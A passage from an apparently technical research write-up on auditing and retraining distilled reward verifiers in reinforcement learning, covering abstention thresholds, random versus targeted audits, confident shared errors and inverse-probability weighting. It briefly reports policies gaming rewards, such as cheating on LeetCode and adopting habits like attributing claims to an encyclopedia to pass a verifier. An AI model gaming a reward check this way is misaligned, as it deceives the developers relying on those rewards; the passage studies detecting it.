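| Uncalibrated threshold on the score | 72.7% | 12.4% | 1.03 |
| Calibrated threshold, no appeals | 73.2% | 7.5% | 1.04 |
| Random appeals | 70.1% | 9.4% | 1.16 |
| Accept, appeal or abstain | 74.1% | 7.0% | 1.16 |
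| Second verifier on every rollout | 73.5% | 6.7% | 1.38 |

Most of the gain came from abstaining. Appeals added 0.9 points of accuracy and raised the share of updates applied from 32% to 41%. The 0.9-point gain is weak evidence that appeals improve accuracy, because an earlier version of the method scores 73.3% in one of Hu and colleagues' tables and 72.4% in another. The uncalibrated threshold selected updates that were wrong more often than the full set. When the researchers made the verifiers' errors correlated, the share of wrong updates under the full method rose to 7.9%.

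Fact-checking systems can use uncertainty to decide when to search. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) describes a system in which a 7-billion-parameter model compares each small factual statement with a passage and outputs the probability that the passage supports it. The system accepts statements that score at least 0.80, rejects those that score 0.25 or less, and searches the web only for the rest. On 300 biomedical claims, removing the search lowered the F1 score from 66.7% to 62.0%. The system was used to check given claims rather than to reward a policy, so no policy was learning to score above 0.80.

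### Errors that confidence does not reveal

Using the distilled model's confidence to decide which claims to verify works only if its confidence is low on the claims it gets wrong. With Vinod and Erk's thresholds, the system would accept the claim that the famous architect designed the town hall, which scores 0.9, and reject the claim naming the correct architect, which scores 0.2, without searching for either. When the distilled model and the policy make the same error, both are often confident in it.

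Auditing the groups with the fewest passes has a similar weakness. Seven of the eight rollouts about the town hall pass, and each of these wrong answers has an advantage of only +0.35, so the group comes near the end of the queue. But the rejected correct answer has an advantage of −2.47, which the ranking leaves out because Li and colleagues assume that the cheap verifier never rejects a correct answer. Auditing all seven passes and applying the reflected penalty would change the correct answer's advantage to +2.47.

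Some audits therefore have to be random. In the earlier example, the developer could use 32 of the 46 verdicts on the groups with the fewest passes, such as six groups with 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 passes. Ten more could go to random rollouts among the other 122 passes. The last four could go to random rejected rollouts, to find correct answers that the distilled model underrates. If eight of the 122 passes are confident shared errors, ten random audits will catch at least one about half the time. Over five such steps, the chance is about 97%. When a random audit catches an error, the developer can audit the rest of that group's passes before applying the penalty. On LeetCode, penalizing single rollouts at random failed to stop the cheating.

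This division is a judgement and has not been tested. The main audit experiments used code and arithmetic checks that took little compute, and Li and colleagues assumed that the stronger check was reliable and that its errors were independent of the policy. They did not test a distilled factuality reward or a slow, fallible teacher. People still need to check a sample of the audited claims, because audits cannot reveal errors that the teacher accepts, whichever claims are chosen.

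### Retraining on the audited rollouts

In the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Moya and colleagues, the low-compute verifier was a fixed program, but a distilled model can learn from audits, so each verdict can correct one reward and improve later ones. At 46 verdicts per step, 100 steps produce 4,600 labels on the policy's recent outputs.

The most useful audits for retraining are not always the most useful for correcting rewards. If all eight rollouts name the famous architect and all pass, they have equal rewards before and after an audit, so the audit changes no advantages. But the audit gives the distilled model eight examples of an answer it wrongly accepts.

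Audited rollouts are also an unrepresentative sample, because the developer chose many of them for their low pass counts. Inverse-probability weights can correct for this without the trouble they cause in GRPO, since no group normalization follows. Suppose the 32 targeted audits in one step find 16 errors and the ten random audits of passes find one. Each random audit represents 12.2 of the 122 remaining passes, so the estimated share of accepted rollouts that are wrong is (16 + 12.2)/154, or 18%. Without the weights, it would be 17/42, or 40%. The developer can also use these weights in the distilled model's training loss. The estimate from a single step is very rough, so the developer should average over many steps.

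Evidence on when to retrain is indirect. Loeffler and colleagues retrained their predictor of molecular binding every 300 to 500 steps, and its predictions for new molecules became much more reliable. Hu and colleagues recalibrated their thresholds but did not retrain the verifier. Recalibrating with every new set of rollouts gave 75.3% accuracy at 1.47 times the basic verifier cost, compared with 74.9% at 1.25 times when they recalibrated less often. When they moved to a different set of mathematics problems with the old thresholds, 10.7% of the applied updates pointed in the wrong direction, compared with 7.4% after recalibration. More frequent recalibration therefore helped little on the same task, but the thresholds needed recalibrating when the task changed.

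Random audits can trigger retraining. Ten audits per step give 200 verdicts in 20 steps. If the reward model's error rate on these audits rises from 10% in one 20-step period to 20% in a later one, the increase is nearly three times its standard error, provided that the audits come from different prompts. This is a good reason to retrain. The developer should mix the new labels with the old ones, so that the reward model can still detect errors the policy has stopped making, and set aside some random audits for testing.

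Retraining can teach the distilled model to stop rewarding a new habit, such as attributing claims to an encyclopedia, and to memorize verdicts on prompts that come up again. It can't teach the model facts, such as birth years, that the teacher has never looked up. If the error rate climbs again soon after each retraining, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help, and it would be better to have a verifier that reads evidence check the claims the model gets wrong.
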